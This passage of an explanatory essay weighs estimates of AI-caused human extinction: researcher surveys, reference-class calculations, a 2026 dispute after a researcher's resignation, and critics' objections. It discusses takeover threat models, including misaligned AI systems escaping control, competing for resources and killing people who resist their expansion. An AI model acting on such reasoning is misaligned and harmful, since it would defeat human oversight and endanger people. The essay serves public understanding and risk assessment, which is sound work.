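Competition between developers could leave several misaligned AI systems in the world instead of one. If those systems raced one another for resources, one that spared people could lose a substantial share of what it would otherwise gain, whereas a system with no rivals would give up almost nothing. Uncontrolled development would then have made competition for resources deadlier without giving any AI a new goal.

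The three explanations interact, so their probabilities can't simply be added up. If an AI killed people for resisting its power plants, that could count as fear or as competition for resources. Preventing the industrial expansion might also remove the AI's reason to fear people, and so save more lives than the probability assigned to expansion alone would suggest.

### What surveys of AI researchers measure

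In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the mean raised by a minority who gave much higher figures. Other versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10%.

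The survey question combines extinction with loss of power, so someone sure that humanity would survive under AI rule could still answer 50%. It also did not ask what would cause the disaster. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and later regretted it, partly because the survey speculated about extinction without specifying a mechanism, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, objecting that some questions required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task.

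Only about 15% of the researchers the team contacted took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace answers this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who started the survey reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

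That last result is strong evidence that committed activists did not produce the 5% figure, but it also suggests that many answers were first impressions. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, and Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable.

Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand. Both groups had chosen to attend a meeting on the subject, and the questions differed somewhat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01%, for LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that people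 use "doom" to mean different outcomes, so this range doesn't measure disagreement about a single question.

### Estimates from past events

Another approach is to find a reference class, a group of similar past events, and count how often they ended badly. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several reference classes for superhuman AI, including the arrival of more capable species, earlier inventions that seemed threatening, and known extinction risks such as asteroids. Depending on how one combines them, the estimated chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 is between one in 10,000 and one in six.

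Much of this range comes from decisions about what to count. No invention has caused human extinction so far, but that doesn't make the risk zero. A standard statistical rule, which Freitas-Groff uses, estimates the risk after *n* harmless cases as

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1).

Counting seven threatening inventions gives about 6%, while counting 80 gives about 0.6%, although the number of observed extinctions is the same.

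Comparisons with animals give the most alarming results. In the worst case Freitas-Groff includes, 67% of species died out. The sources for these comparisons also cover the loss of large animals shortly after humans reached new lands. But the weighted average across all comparisons with newly capable species is under 7%. Freitas-Groff concludes that the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

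The same exercise puts AI's share of the resources that humans now control at between 5% and 60%. This supports the view that AI is more likely to take much of humanity's power than to kill everyone. The exercise doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because it counts extinct species without separating those that people killed as threats from those that lost their food or habitat. Freitas-Groff recommends starting with these figures and adjusting them for what is different about AI.

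### The dispute over Coxon's resignation

These estimates reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

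Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton told the BBC this estimate was "not unreasonable".

Both researchers were describing future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Hubinger as saying the worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Their timeframes also differed, as Coxon's "the end of the decade" was little more than three years away, while Hubinger was talking about ten years.

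Hubinger's account puts uncontrolled development first, but it doesn't explain why an AI that had escaped control would kill everyone. Christiano was more confident about the loss of control than about the deaths that might follow. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people "could" then die.

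Two people can also agree on a 10% chance of extinction for very different reasons. One might put the chance of an AI takeover at 40% and, like Greenblatt, the chance of extinction if it happens at 25%. Another might put them at 10.5% and 95%, which also gives about 10%. The first thinks people would lose power in a takeover but probably survive, while the second thinks a takeover is unlikely but would almost certainly be fatal. Neither estimate shows how much of the danger comes from fear, resources or something else, so a high estimate from a well-informed person isn't evidence for any one of the three explanations.

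### Critics of the estimates

Some critics think nobody should assign such probabilities. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes such estimates as "bullshitting and spitballing" by people who have no framework for making them and know little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. Grace replies that people can't avoid guessing about the future, because any decision to hurry or regulate a technology depends on a guess. This is a good reason to ask researchers what they think, but it doesn't make their exact numbers reliable.

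Ball objects to the framing more than to the numbers. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations are too powerful for anyone else to understand. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone. He is right that skill at training models doesn't make someone an expert on human survival. But the industry didn't invent the concern. Butler, Turing and Good all wrote about machines gaining power over people long before today's AI companies existed.

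In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that AI is already causing harm and that constant talk of extinction has made things worse, because each warning brings AI companies more investment. Van Erven also considers this talk a distraction from more urgent problems. Grace told Scientific American that the various concerns add up to a stronger case for being careful. They can still compete for money and attention, so her answer is most convincing for measures that address both current harms and extinction risk, such as independent testing. If warnings do attract investors, that is a reason to be careful about how people make them, but it doesn't show they are false.

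The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the idea of superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a convincing reason why progress should stop just before human level. AI's recent record in mathematics supports Alexander on this point, though progress in mathematics doesn't require the slow physical experiments that many other fields do.

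Even if Alexander is right, his reply wouldn't answer Marcus's objection. Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how one with a motive to take over would kill every human. RAND's researchers studied this in detail and found that killing everyone would be very hard.
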